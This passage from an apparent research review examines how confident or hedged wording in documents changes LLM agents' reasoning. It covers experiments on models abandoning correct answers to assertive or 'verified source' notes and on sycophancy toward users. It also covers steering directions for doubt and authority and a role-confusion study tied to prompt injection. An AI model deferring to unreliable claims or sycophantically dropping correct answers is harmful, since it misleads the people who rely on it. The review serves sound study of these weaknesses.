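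Any fixed word list will still misread some sentences. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a long remark by the investor Ray Dalio that begins "I think for everyone". A keyword method classed the remark as emphatic because it contained "everyone", while a language model classed it as hedged because "I think" presents the whole remark as an opinion. Adding "I think" to the list of hedges would help, but the list still would not show how much of the sentence the phrase qualifies.

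Different models also hedge in different words. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) builds a separate dictionary of markers for each model from samples of its reasoning, because a shared list can miss a model's own phrasing. This difference would matter for any comparison of S between gpt-4.1 and Qwen3-32B.

The definition of S also differs between agents. For Reflexion, it covers the self-critique as well as the thoughts, and a self-critique will probably contain more hedges even when every document is plain, because it is written to find errors. For Tree of Thoughts, S comes from the voting module's scores instead of marker words. Values of S from the three agents are therefore not directly comparable.

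### How far the numbers go

Zhou and Wang's step-by-step account of the effect is based on a single run, in which the agent read a hesitant document and failed a HotpotQA question. They report that V rose above 0.8 soon after the agent read the document, that S fell below 0, and that the agent looped without reaching an answer. The formula for S divides one count by another, so it cannot give a negative value. The plotted values must come from a different or rescaled formula.

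They also say the low S prevented the agent from finishing. But S summarizes the agent's wording, and the document could have caused both the low values and the failure to finish.

A run that never reaches an answer also cannot be typical, because gpt-4.1's exact match fell only from 0.84 to 0.83 as a ReAct agent and from 0.87 to 0.85 as a Reflexion agent. Most agents that read the hesitant document still reached the right answer, but by a longer route. The failed run shows the worst outcome, which may be rare.

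According to the abstract, the rewriting increased reasoning steps by up to 4.4 times. The main table gives tokens, not steps, and its largest increase is 2.9-fold. Because the ReAct agent is limited to ten steps, its step count could increase 4.4-fold only if it took at most 2.3 steps with the original documents. The 4.4 figure may come from one question or one group of runs. Zhou and Wang also list Google's gemini-2.5-pro among their models, but the main table has no results for it.

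The scores come without question counts or confidence intervals. If each score came from 100 questions, and if we treat the two sets of runs as independent, a 95% interval for Qwen3-32B's 17-point fall would run from about 4 to 30 points. With 1,000 questions, it would run from about 13 to 21. The fall is probably real in either case, but with 100 questions the six-point gap between the over-certain rewrite and the open instruction could easily be chance.

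Comparing the same questions across versions would narrow these intervals. Repeated runs of each question are especially necessary for token counts, because a few very long runs can raise the average.

Zhou and Wang conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable to hesitant text because they are better at imitating it. Their main table can't support this, because it shows gpt-4.1 only with hesitant documents on HotpotQA and Qwen3-32B only with over-certain documents on FEVER. The outcome that changed also differed between the two models. Without results for both models on both tones, we do not know whether Qwen3-32B would have searched longer than gpt-4.1 after reading a hesitant page. In the dialogue experiment by Blevins and colleagues, larger models tended, if anything, to converge slightly less on their partner's style.

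The paper also appears to be unfinished. According to its appendix, details of the rewriting, the measures and the agents' prompts will follow "once the experiments are finalized". Other researchers would need those details to repeat the work.

### Tone, or a claim about the evidence?

A more basic difficulty is that the rewritten documents contained new claims about how good the evidence was, although the facts about the subject stayed the same. The hesitant documents added "perhaps" and "it appears", but also indicated that the documentation was incomplete. The over-certain ones presented facts as common knowledge.

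A statement that the records of Marsh's early life are incomplete adds information, as a mention of her birth certificate does, and a careful researcher who read it might well look for another source. Whether hedged wording alone should change a reader's belief is a separate question. Zhou and Wang's agents may have adopted the text's hesitant tone, or they may have responded sensibly to being told that the record had gaps, and their token counts would look the same in either case.

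The comparison documents kept their original wording, so they cannot show whether tone or the rewriting itself made the difference. Rewriting a document in any tone can change its length, its order and how easy it is to find the relevant sentence. If the token counts include the text that the model reads, a longer document raises the count each time the model rereads its context. A neutral rewrite of about the same length would have helped to separate these effects from tone.

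Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi (2026), in *DoubtBench*, show how misleading prompts can be when they combine doubt with an instruction to check, as Zhou and Wang's cautious instruction does. They gave six small open models 6,400 generated tasks with exact answers. Each task came with a plain prompt, with a sentence of self-doubt, with an instruction to check the answer, and with both the doubt and the instruction.

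When the task did not ask for written reasoning, the sentence of self-doubt alone raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B by 12.1 points. The instruction to check alone raised it by 15.0 points, and adding the self-doubt to that instruction changed accuracy by only another 0.6 points. By contrast, self-doubt alone lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini by 0.3 points, but added 5.3 points when the prompt also told the model to check. Averaged over tasks that did and did not ask for written reasoning, the extra effect of self-doubt ranged from −1.43 to +2.59 points across the six models.

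Accuracy did not change in Zhou and Wang's hesitant condition, so response length is more relevant. Ahuja and colleagues report how often models hit their output limit before giving a final answer. Adding doubt to the instruction to check raised this rate from 4.8% to 10.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, but made almost no difference for Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Doubtful wording can apparently prolong reasoning in some models but not others.

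That doubt was in the instructions, however, and concerned the model's own answer, whereas a hesitant biography contains doubt about Marsh. Ahuja and colleagues also used only one sentence of self-doubt, without a neutral sentence of the same length as a control, so the longer instructions could have caused some of the added length.

### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of Zhou and Wang's experiment. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test, in *CODE*. They found that contradictions in a retrieved passage caused most of the extra reasoning in five commercial models, and that changes of style usually added less. They did not test those styles without a contradiction, so their result does not show how a hesitant but consistent document would affect reasoning. It does suggest that a document that casts doubt on its own evidence could prolong reasoning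 more through its content than through its tone.

Xiao and Yu used the kind of controls that Zhou and Wang's design lacks, though they did not vary tone. They held each question and collection of documents fixed, gave paired conditions the same number of tool calls, and reported confidence intervals. To study the effect of past failures, they compared agents given a history of ten fruitless steps with agents given a neutral history of the same shape and length, so that the amount of text alone could not explain a difference.

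After the fruitless history, agents were often less likely to switch to a productive line of search. The drop was 0 to 17 points for eight models and 64 points for Qwen3-Next. Describing the same history as someone else's work made no detectable difference.

This is another possible explanation for a long run that begins with a hesitant document. The document might prompt one unnecessary search, and the record of that failed search might then lead the agent to keep searching. In that case, the later searches would have little to do with the document's tone, and an agent whose first search failed for some other reason could also keep searching.

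The order of the documents may matter too. Xiao and Yu moved the document that supported the wrong answer from below the correct one to first place, and detected an effect in nine models, whose agents became 8 to 66 points more likely to adopt the wrong answer. When agents received all the evidence in full at the start, they detected no effect in nine of the ten models. A rewritten document could therefore have much more influence at the top of a results page than in fourth place, and more on an agent that chooses what to open than on one that receives every document at once.

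## Does confident or hedged wording change what a model concludes, and should it?

Zhou and Wang's agents misjudged more claims after reading an over-certain document, but the documents differed in content as well as tone. Simpler experiments keep a claim the same, change only how confidently it is worded, and record a model's answer to a single question. They show more clearly whether wording changes a conclusion, though they can't show whether it makes an agent search longer.

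### Two early experiments

In 2023, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues added 50 different phrases after trivia questions and had a model complete the sentence. Most of the phrases expressed certainty or doubt, such as "I'm certain it's" and "I think it's". They used 200 questions from each of three collections, plus 53 questions about capital cities. OpenAI's GPT-3 got only 14% of the capital city questions right after "We realize it's", but got all of them right after many of the other phrases.

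GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases that weaken a claim and 40% of the time after phrases that strengthen one, averaged over the four collections. Factive verbs such as "realize" caused most of that gap. Phrases that mentioned a source, such as "Online says it's", raised accuracy in three of the four collections. In a comparison of six models, accuracy was higher with hedges than with boosters by 7.6 percentage points in GPT-3 and 2.9 points in GPT-4.

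None of these phrases was attached to a claim, because the sentence stopped just before the answer and the model completed it. "I'm certain it's" therefore worked as the start of the model's own reply, so the result is only weak evidence of whether a model accepts the claims in a confidently worded document.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) came closer to that question in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected real web passages on both sides of contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. For Meta's Llama 2, the collection had 238 questions and 2,208 passages, averaging 365 words each. They gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", in both orders, and recorded its answer. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported.

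They then edited the passages. The win rate rose substantially when they added an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question. Stylistic changes, including more confident wording and added scientific references, mostly had no effect or lowered it slightly. The study covered five models, including GPT-4.

The two experiments seem to disagree about how much wording matters, but differences in their design could explain the disagreement. A three-word phrase right before the answer is likely to have more influence than a few words expressing confidence in a 365-word passage. A win rate also changes only when the model switches sides, so a confident tone could raise the model's belief from 0.6 to 0.8 without changing the win rate. Wan and colleagues told the models to use only the supplied text, whereas an agent can usually weigh a document against what it already knows.

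### Confident claims against correct answers

Several experiments from the autumn of 2026 tested whether a confident claim can move a model away from a correct answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) used 300 multiple-choice questions that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven preliminary trials. Ni then added a note favouring a wrong option. The assertive version was "The answer is B." and the hedged version was "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure." Some notes also contained a persuasive but false argument for that option.

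The table gives the share of wrong answers for two of the three supposed writers and two of the three positions in the prompt. Without a note, the model was wrong 0.9% of the time.

| Writer and tone | No argument, before the question | No argument, after the options | False argument, before the question | False argument, after the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session organiser, assertive | 29.3% | 49.9% | 90.0% | 81.9% |
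| Session organiser, hedged | 9.3% | 12.2% | 64.5% | 32.0% |
| Another participant, assertive | 12.5% | 17.8% | 66.1% | 26.8% |
| Another participant, hedged | 6.1% | 6.6% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Averaged over all writers and positions, assertive wording added 16 points of error when the note had no argument and 27 points when it had one. The hedged version is a few words longer, and extra text alone can reduce errors. When Ni attached a paragraph of unrelated everyday sentences to a note, errors fell by 4 to 7 points. But that paragraph was about as long as the whole false argument, so the length of the hedge probably explains little of the 16-point gap. The effect was smaller, but in the same direction, with a second, independently written set of notes.

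Arguments mattered more than tone. On average, the model was wrong about 47% of the time after a hedged note with a false argument, compared with about 26% after an assertive note with no argument. A web page with hedged wording can therefore still mislead a model if it contains a persuasive argument.

Qwen3.5-27B is only one model, but a much larger study also found that confidence matters. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions, together with a user's opinion in 21 phrasings. The speaker's confidence was among the three features that made the most difference. Of all the phrasings, "I am not very sure that the answer is X" influenced the models least, whether X was right or wrong, so hedging made them less likely to accept correct claims as well as incorrect ones.

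The phrasing with the largest effect in that study was unrelated to confidence. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X" and then asked "What do we think the answer is?", a wrong X cut accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Attributing X to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, a drop of 16 points.

*AfriSyCo* (2026), a test built around African-language content, measured the effect of assertive framing in seven models and found it positive in all of them, ranging from 9.2 to 47.0 points. The effect also depended on prompt format, averaging 20.1 points in one format and 42.5 in another. In a separate check in Twi, a language of Ghana, paraphrasing the prompt reduced how often Qwen3-8B chose the suggested answer from 70.8% to 4.2%. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly dependable, but a figure such as Ni's 16 points may not carry over to another prompt.

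Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, varied how authoritative a source sounded. They asked models trivia questions, let them answer in their own words, and counted how often a note suggesting a wrong answer made a model switch to it from the correct one. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified source" changed the most. Of the two wordings in between, the more authoritative one did not always change more answers.

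The "verified source" changed 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of the eight models tested, but only 0.6% in the eighth, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the word "verified" conveys information as well as tone, because it means that somebody has checked the claim. The hedged wording was tested only on the open-weight models, so it is unclear whether tone alone affects Gemini.

### Why the results differ

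Doubtful wording does not always change a model's answers. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Each question appeared without a warning and with each of three increasingly strong warnings. The mildest was that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's accuracy was 82.8% without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell the most, from 70.6% to 68.2%. The models' stated confidence fell by only about 1 to 4 points.

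The paper's abstract reports that accuracy degrades as uncertainty increases, but its figures for the warnings do not show this. The results probably differ from Ni's mainly because the warnings did not favour any answer. A note that names option B suggests a specific answer, and the note's tone affects whether the model chooses it. A general warning can only make the model less confident in the answer it would already give.

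The effect of confident wording on accuracy also depends on whether the claim is true. In Ni's experiment, confident wording lowered accuracy because the claim was false. If the notes had been right, the same wording would probably have helped, since Seo and colleagues found that unsure wording also weakened correct claims. In Kaitlyn Zhou's experiment, confident phrases lowered accuracy with no claim present, so the drop had a different cause.

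The effect may also depend on who makes the claim. Kumar and Chopra compared their verified source with a user who claimed to be an expert and "pretty sure". The source increased GPT-5.4's wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user slightly reduced them. For xAI's Grok 4.20, the source increased wrong answers by 79.6 points and the user by 0.8. Qwen3.5-27B responded similarly to both. The two cues differed in confidence as well as speaker, but Kumar and Chopra also found partly separate internal directions for them, which suggests that the speaker matters independently of confidence.

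This helps explain why, in the study by Seo and colleagues, it made almost no difference whether users described themselves as experts, yet an expert whom the user cited was among the stronger influences. A retrieved document is more like a cited expert than like a user, so experiments on users' opinions may underestimate its influence. Training against flattery often targets agreement with users, so it may not reduce a document's influence much.

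Models are also harder to mislead on questions they reliably answer correctly. Using an independently written set of prompts, Ni compared the 300 well-known questions with 100 that the model answered correctly only some of the time. An assertive note after the options raised the error rate from 0.9% to 15.0% on the first set and from 14.8% to 50.2% on the second.

In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) found a similar pattern with 12 health claims. They asked four models how far they agreed with each claim, then presented a counter-claim with different levels of authority and evidence. They scored each change of stance relative to the strength of the challenge. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.26 on clearly false claims and 0.73 on claims that were broadly defensible but too absolute. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model was too easily swayed, because giving up an absolute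 claim can be an improvement.

A model's earlier reasoning can also protect its answer. On the less certain questions, a wrong note with no argument changed 27.6% of the answers that Qwen3.5-27B had first got right. When the prompt also contained the model's earlier reasoning, the note left only 1.9% of them wrong. The protection was about as strong when Ni presented that reasoning as another participant's. But the reasoning also protected mistakes. With it in the prompt, a correct note fixed only 23.3% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 80.2% without it. A confident document may therefore influence an agent more before the agent has written down a conclusion than afterwards.

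A model's age only partly explains how easily a text sways it. GPT-3 was far more sensitive than GPT-4 to the phrases in Kaitlyn Zhou's experiment, and larger models adopted wrong opinions less often in the study by Seo and colleagues. But when shown the same verified source, GPT-5.4 abandoned 44.7% of its correct answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 0.6%, though both models are recent.

### Retrieval can change answers without any change of tone

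A document's content alone can change how confident a model is. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*, calculated models' confidence from the probabilities of their output tokens. Correct context made the models more accurate and more confident, while misleading context often led to confident wrong answers. A biography that states a wrong birth date with too much certainty could therefore make an agent sure of that date even if the biography's tone had no effect.

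Irrelevant documents can instead make a model refuse questions it could otherwise answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on simple factual questions that it could usually answer without documents. The model refused none of these questions when it had no documents, 35.5% when it had ten irrelevant passages, and none when one of the ten passages was relevant.

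If a hesitant rewrite happened to bury Marsh's birth date, a refusal of this kind could be mistaken for a response to the tone.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested models against the standard that irrelevant evidence should not change a hypothesis's probability. When they paired science questions with passages meant for other questions, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. GPT-4o's confidence fell from 0.925 to 0.861. The passages were taken at random from other questions, so they didn't justify lower confidence in the way that a failed search for the answer might.

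### What should a hedge do to a reader's belief?

A good reasoner should sometimes respond to a hedge. How strongly it should respond depends on how often writers hedge when they are right compared with when they are wrong.

Suppose that an agent has read that Elena Marsh was born on 4 March 1961. Before it considers the tone, it gives the date a probability of 0.70. Suppose also that the biography's writers hedge 20% of the dates they get right and 50% of the dates they get wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a hedged date is right is

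(0.70 × 0.2) / (0.70 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48.

A drop from 0.70 to 0.48 is therefore the correct response. If the agent ignored the hedge, it would be throwing away information.

Plain wording is informative too. These writers leave 80% of their right dates and 50% of their wrong dates unhedged, so an unhedged date should raise the agent's belief to

(0.70 × 0.8) / (0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.56 / 0.71 ≈ 0.79.

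If a researcher instead assigns the tone by tossing a coin, and the agent knows this, the hedge is equally likely whether the date is right or wrong. The same wording then carries no information about the date, so the agent's belief should stay at 0.70.

Paired documents fall between these cases. The researcher chooses the tone, but the agent usually isn't told this and may treat the page as an ordinary biography. If its belief weakens, tone has influenced the agent, but its reasoning may still be correct given the information it has. To show an error, the researcher would have to tell the agent that the tone was chosen at random and find that its belief still changed.

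How much a model should adjust for wording also depends on the kind of writing. Academic authors hedge many claims out of convention. If they hedge 60% of their true claims and 70% of their false ones, a hedge should lower a model's confidence in a claim only from 0.70 to about 0.67. Similarly, a booster such as "undoubtedly" should raise confidence if writers use it more often for true claims than for false ones, but should make no difference if careless writers use it for everything.

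The strength of a piece of evidence can be separated from the reader's starting belief. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, use a measure called the weight of evidence. In the first Marsh example, it is

10 × log₁₀(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ −4 decibans,

where a deciban is a unit on a logarithmic scale of odds. The same hedge would lower a belief of 0.95 only to about 0.88, but its weight would still be −4 decibans. A researcher who compares a well-informed agent with a poorly informed one should therefore compare weights, because the same fair reading of a hedge produces different drops in probability.

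A hedge should also count only once. An agent that reads "it appears that" and copies the phrase into its notes may later treat the note as a second reason for doubt. If it subtracted the same 4 decibans again, its belief would fall from 0.48 to about 0.27, although it had learned nothing new.

### Which responses are mistakes?

Giving a claim less weight when the speaker admits to being unsure is reasonable, so the difference in how the model treated assertive and hedged notes in Ni's experiment is partly justified. A more serious problem is that the model often gave up answers it otherwise reliably got right.

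A simple rule gives a rough test of that. Let m be the probability that the model is right and r the probability that the source is right. If every wrong answer is equally likely, and the two make their mistakes independently, the source's answer is more probable than the model's when

r / (1 − r) > m / (1 − m),

which is the same as r > m. The model should therefore switch only if the source is more reliable than it is.

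Qwen3.5-27B answered about 99% of Ni's well-known questions correctly, but an assertive note from another participant, placed after the options, raised its error rate to 17.8%. Unless participants are right more than 99% of the time, which the prompt gave no reason to think, most of those errors came from bad reasoning. Deferring to the session organiser is easier to defend, because an organiser might have the answer key.

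Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested whether models use information about a source's reliability. They asked four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages, and the models answered without written reasoning. Some prompts said that a source had chosen a particular wrong option and stated how often that source was right. The last three columns show how often models switched to that option, counting only questions they had answered correctly without the source.

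| Model | Accuracy without a source | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.4% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.2% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma's pattern is the closest to what the rule prescribes, although the last column makes it look the most gullible. A model that is right about half the time should usually follow a source that is right 90% of the time and ignore one that is right 20% of the time. Qwen3-32B followed both about equally often, which is hard to justify whatever its confidence in its own answers. GPT-5.4 also barely responded to the stated reliability, but that could be reasonable if it discounted the 90% claim because it was unsupported.

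Ravikiran and Vohra caution that judging whether the models relied too much on the source would require knowing how confident the models were in each answer. Still, a low rate of switching does not by itself show good judgement, because a model that never changes its answer would do perfectly in an experiment where every note is wrong and badly in one where every note is right.

The 29-point drop in response to "we think" is very probably an error, because "we" gives no more reason than "I" to believe that the answer is X, unless it means that several people have checked. Ignoring doubtful wording may be sensible for the doctors' exam questions, because the warnings were attached to complete questions and a careful reader could see that nothing important was missing. Tahermazandarani and colleagues instead treat the models' steady confidence as a failure to take in uncertainty. Mistral 7B's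 stated confidence was unreasonable even without a warning, since it averaged 0.99 while the model was right only half the time.

In another test, which more closely resembles reading a hesitant document, Kim and colleagues gave models explanations that reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. On science questions, these explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 85%, about as much as proper evidence did. Its average stated confidence was 0.84, compared with 0.85 with no evidence and 0.94 with proper evidence. GPT-3.5 therefore accepted the answers without stating higher confidence, though its confidence rose slightly when the researchers measured it from token probabilities.

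Kim and colleagues regard this as a failure to handle unreliable evidence. But the lower stated confidence seems partly justified, because a guess deserves less trust than a textbook. Whether GPT-3.5 should have adopted the guesses depends on how often such guesses are right. In this test they always were, but GPT-3.5 had no access to that information.

Newer models also have trouble judging how much weight to give evidence. Igoe and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models up to 16 experimental results, one at a time, and asked after each how probable a biological hypothesis was. On average, supporting results raised the models' estimates, opposing results lowered them, and inconclusive results had little effect. But the models changed their estimates more than the results justified, and the order of the results also affected their estimates. Under Bayes' rule, the final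 estimate should be the same in any order.

These results were measurements rather than hedges, so they do not show that models overreact to tone. But if models handle hedges in the same way, an agent could be right to lower its confidence in Marsh's birth date and still lower it far too much. Its conclusion might also depend on whether it read the hedged biography before or after a birth register.

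Whether the agent should then search again is a separate decision. At a probability of 0.48, checking a birth register is probably worthwhile if the date matters. Rereading the same biography isn't worthwhile, however doubtful its wording, because it would provide no new evidence about when Marsh was born.

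## What in the model could carry tone from a document into its reasoning?

If an agent reads the hesitant biography of Elena Marsh and then writes a hesitant thought, something inside the model has to connect the two. Four mechanisms are the main candidates, and they could work together. Most of the evidence for them comes from experiments on other questions, so its relevance depends on how closely each experiment resembles an agent reading a page.

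### Inferring the kind of text

A language model can predict text better if it can infer what kind of document it is reading. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish" without being told to name nationalities.

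On their account, every training document has a hidden property, called a concept, that shapes it from beginning to end. In short Wikipedia biographies, for example, a nationality usually follows the name and an occupation follows the nationality. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Its prediction is then an average over all possible concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

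p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

As the prompt includes more examples, the weight shifts to the concept they share. The inference is implicit, meaning the model predicts as if it had done this calculation.

Xie and colleagues did not study tone, but tone could be part of a concept. Suppose a model has learned that documents on contested subjects hedge 40% of their sentences and documents on settled subjects hedge 10%. Before reading a page, it gives a probability of 0.2 to the page being contested. After three hedged sentences, that probability becomes

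(0.2 × 0.4³) / (0.2 × 0.4³ + 0.8 × 0.1³) = 0.0128 / 0.0136 ≈ 0.94.

The chance that the next sentence is hedged rises from 0.16 to about 0.38. The table shows how this happens and includes a plain page for comparison.

| What the model has read | Probability that the page is contested | Chance that the next sentence is hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| One hedged sentence | 0.50 | 0.25 |
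| Two hedged sentences | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Three hedged sentences | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Three plain sentences | 0.07 | 0.12 |

A model that worked like this could follow a document's tone without copying its phrases. For example, it might write "perhaps" after reading "it appears" three times.

The calculation probably overstates the effect, because it treats each hedge as independent evidence. Hyland observed that hedges cluster, so a second or third hedge near the first gives less evidence about the kind of document.

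A more serious problem is that 0.38 is the chance of a hedge in the next sentence of the same page, whereas an agent's thought is a different text by a different writer. To predict the thought's tone, we would need to know how often agents hedge after reading contested and settled pages. If those rates were 12% and 10%, the same three sentences would raise the chance of a hedged thought only from 0.104 to 0.119. The model would be just as confident that the page was contested, but its own reasoning would hardly change.

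The theory has some support. Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised model learns from its prompt in this way, provided the right concept is distinct enough from the others. They also trained small networks on artificial documents and found the hidden concepts were crucial for learning from examples. But the proof assumes the model has matched its training text exactly, and it does not cover the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. That later training tends to weaken convergence. The theory also does not explain why larger models in the experiments learned better from their prompts than smaller ones, even when they predicted the training text no better.

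### Telling its own words from other people's

Tone could pass more easily from a document into the model's reasoning if the model did not clearly separate the two. The software around a model tags each part of the context as a system instruction, a user's message, the model's reasoning, its answer or the output of a tool. A retrieved biography is tagged as tool output.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect a model's internal processing. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers put the same passages of ordinary web text inside each kind of tag and trained a probe to predict from a token's activations which tag surrounded it. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For each token, it gives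 a probability for every role, such as P(reasoning | activations).

They then applied the probe to a harmless conversation in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average, compared with 3% for the user's words and 5% for the model's answers. After the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still registered at 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the model's reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% and as the user's words at 2%.

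Although the probe had learned only about tags, it also responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that style and tags affect the same internal representation, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict. They found the same pattern in 200 real conversations with each of four models. When they tagged users' messages as tool output, the messages still registered as users' words at 76% to 88% and as tool output at no more than 20%. In separate tests of attacks, text that registered more strongly as a trusted role was more likely to change the model's behavior.

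In the dialogue experiment by Blevins and colleagues, models sounded more like the speaker whose part they had taken than like the other speaker. If a model treats a retrieved page partly as its own reasoning, the page's tone may influence the model in a similar way. Weak separation between the model's own text and other text would also fit the experiments by Xiao and Yu and by Ni, where presenting an earlier record as the model's own or as someone else's made little difference.

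But the biography of Marsh does not sound like a model's reasoning. It describes somebody else in full sentences, while the reasoning in the gardening conversation consisted of clipped notes about what the user wanted. This mechanism should therefore carry tone more easily from a forum post in which someone thinks aloud than from an encyclopedia or a tax office's website. No published test appears to have compared these kinds of documents.

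The probe has to divide 100% among a few roles, so a high percentage shows which of those roles a passage most resembles. The model might still treat the passage differently from its own text in some respects.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the enthusiastic tone of a product page could make an agent more enthusiastic, and therefore more willing to recommend the product. They present this as speculation and did not test it.

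### Directions for doubt and authority

A document's tone could also reach the reasoning through activations that reading and writing share. If the same pattern of activations is involved in reading doubtful text and in writing it, reading a doubtful document could make the model's own reasoning more doubtful.

Researchers look for such patterns by comparing averages. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trivia questions and picked out the questions that drew the most and the least hedged answers. They then calculated

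r = mean activations before hedged answers − mean activations before plain answers.

The result, r, is an activation direction. To test it, they steered the models, which means adding a multiple of r to the activations h as the model works:

h → h + αr.

A positive α made the answers more hedged, and a negative α made them less so. This held in all three models, and a direction derived from one set of questions also changed how hedged the answers were on two other sets.

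Ji and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were about their answers by sampling several answers to each question and checking how much those answers differed in meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this uncertainty and the amount of hedging was 0.59 on one set of questions and 0.05 on another. So a document could in principle make a model hedge more without making it more uncertain.

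An agent that reads a hesitant biography could also lose some confidence but still write plainly. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. The answers were a few words long and contained no hedges. When the researchers copied the activations from just after the answer to one question into the same position after the answer to another, the second confidence rating moved towards the first. The model had therefore formed something like a level of confidence before it had to state one, without relying on hedging words.

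Steering experiments show that a direction can change what a model writes, but not that it normally does, because the researcher chooses the steering strength and may produce a state that no document would. These two studies also derived their directions from models answering questions, so they do not show that reading someone else's hedges activates the same patterns.

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) study a case closer to that of a document. They used words that express doubt or certainty to build directions for four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and uncertainty with no particular cause. They tested these directions on three reasoning models. In one test, they changed the activations only while the model was reading the prompt, and the model could still hesitate over simple questions when it wrote afterwards. When they instead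 pushed the activations along the ambiguity direction during a stretch of reasoning, the model lost confidence in that stretch.

Doubt that arises while a model is reading can therefore persist while it writes. But Braun and colleagues introduced the doubt themselves, and they illustrate the effect mainly with examples, so its reliability is unclear. Their four directions could help show whether the agents in Zhou and Wang's experiment responded to hedges or to statements that the record was incomplete, since the hesitant rewrites contained both. If the rewrites mainly activated the direction for missing information, the agents were probably responding to the statements about the record.

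### How a doubtful claim loses influence

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested whether a direction matters when researchers don't intervene on it. They gave models false claims about familiar things and varied how authoritative the claims sounded. For example, they wrote "The grass is definitely purple" in one version and called the same claim an unverified rumor in another. When asked for the color, Qwen2.5-7B followed the false claim 90% of the time in the authoritative versions and 14% of the time in the doubtful ones.

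The researchers found a direction that separated the two versions. Adding it to the doubtful prompts raised the figure from 14% to 76%, and subtracting it from the authoritative prompts lowered the figure from 90% to 6%. The amount added or subtracted was three or four times the average difference between authoritative and doubtful prompts.

They then ran a gentler test. For each pair of prompts, they measured how far the activations lay along the direction in one version and gave that value to the other version, at eight layers, leaving everything else unchanged. If p_H and p_L are the rates at which the model follows the authoritative and doubtful claims, and p_{L←H} is the rate for doubtful claims with the authoritative value, the effect is

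[(p_{L←H} − p_L) + (p_H − p_{H←L})] / (p_H − p_L).

This came to 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B, while random directions had almost no effect. The formula adds the effects of two exchanges, so a direction that fully explained the difference would score 200%. On average, an exchange moved Qwen about a third of the way from one version's behaviour to the other's. The direction accounts for some, but not most, of the natural effect of authority.

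In their most relevant test for tone, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen's choices by only about one percentage point. These phrases express only the speaker's confidence, whereas calling a claim an unverified rumor gives information about its source. This suggests that the direction tracks authority more than tone. That may not hold for every model or kind of question, since Ni found that assertive notes misled Qwen3.5-27B much more often than hedged ones.

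Shih and colleagues also show why detecting a property in a model's activations doesn't establish that it affects the model's output. They took an authority direction from questions about countries and applied it to questions about US states, and vice versa. The direction distinguished authoritative from doubtful prompts almost perfectly, but changing it at any single layer altered the model's choices by less than 4 percentage points. Similarly, a probe might detect doubt in an agent that has just read the hesitant biography, even if that doubt had no effect on the agent's next thought.

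### Hesitation that feeds itself

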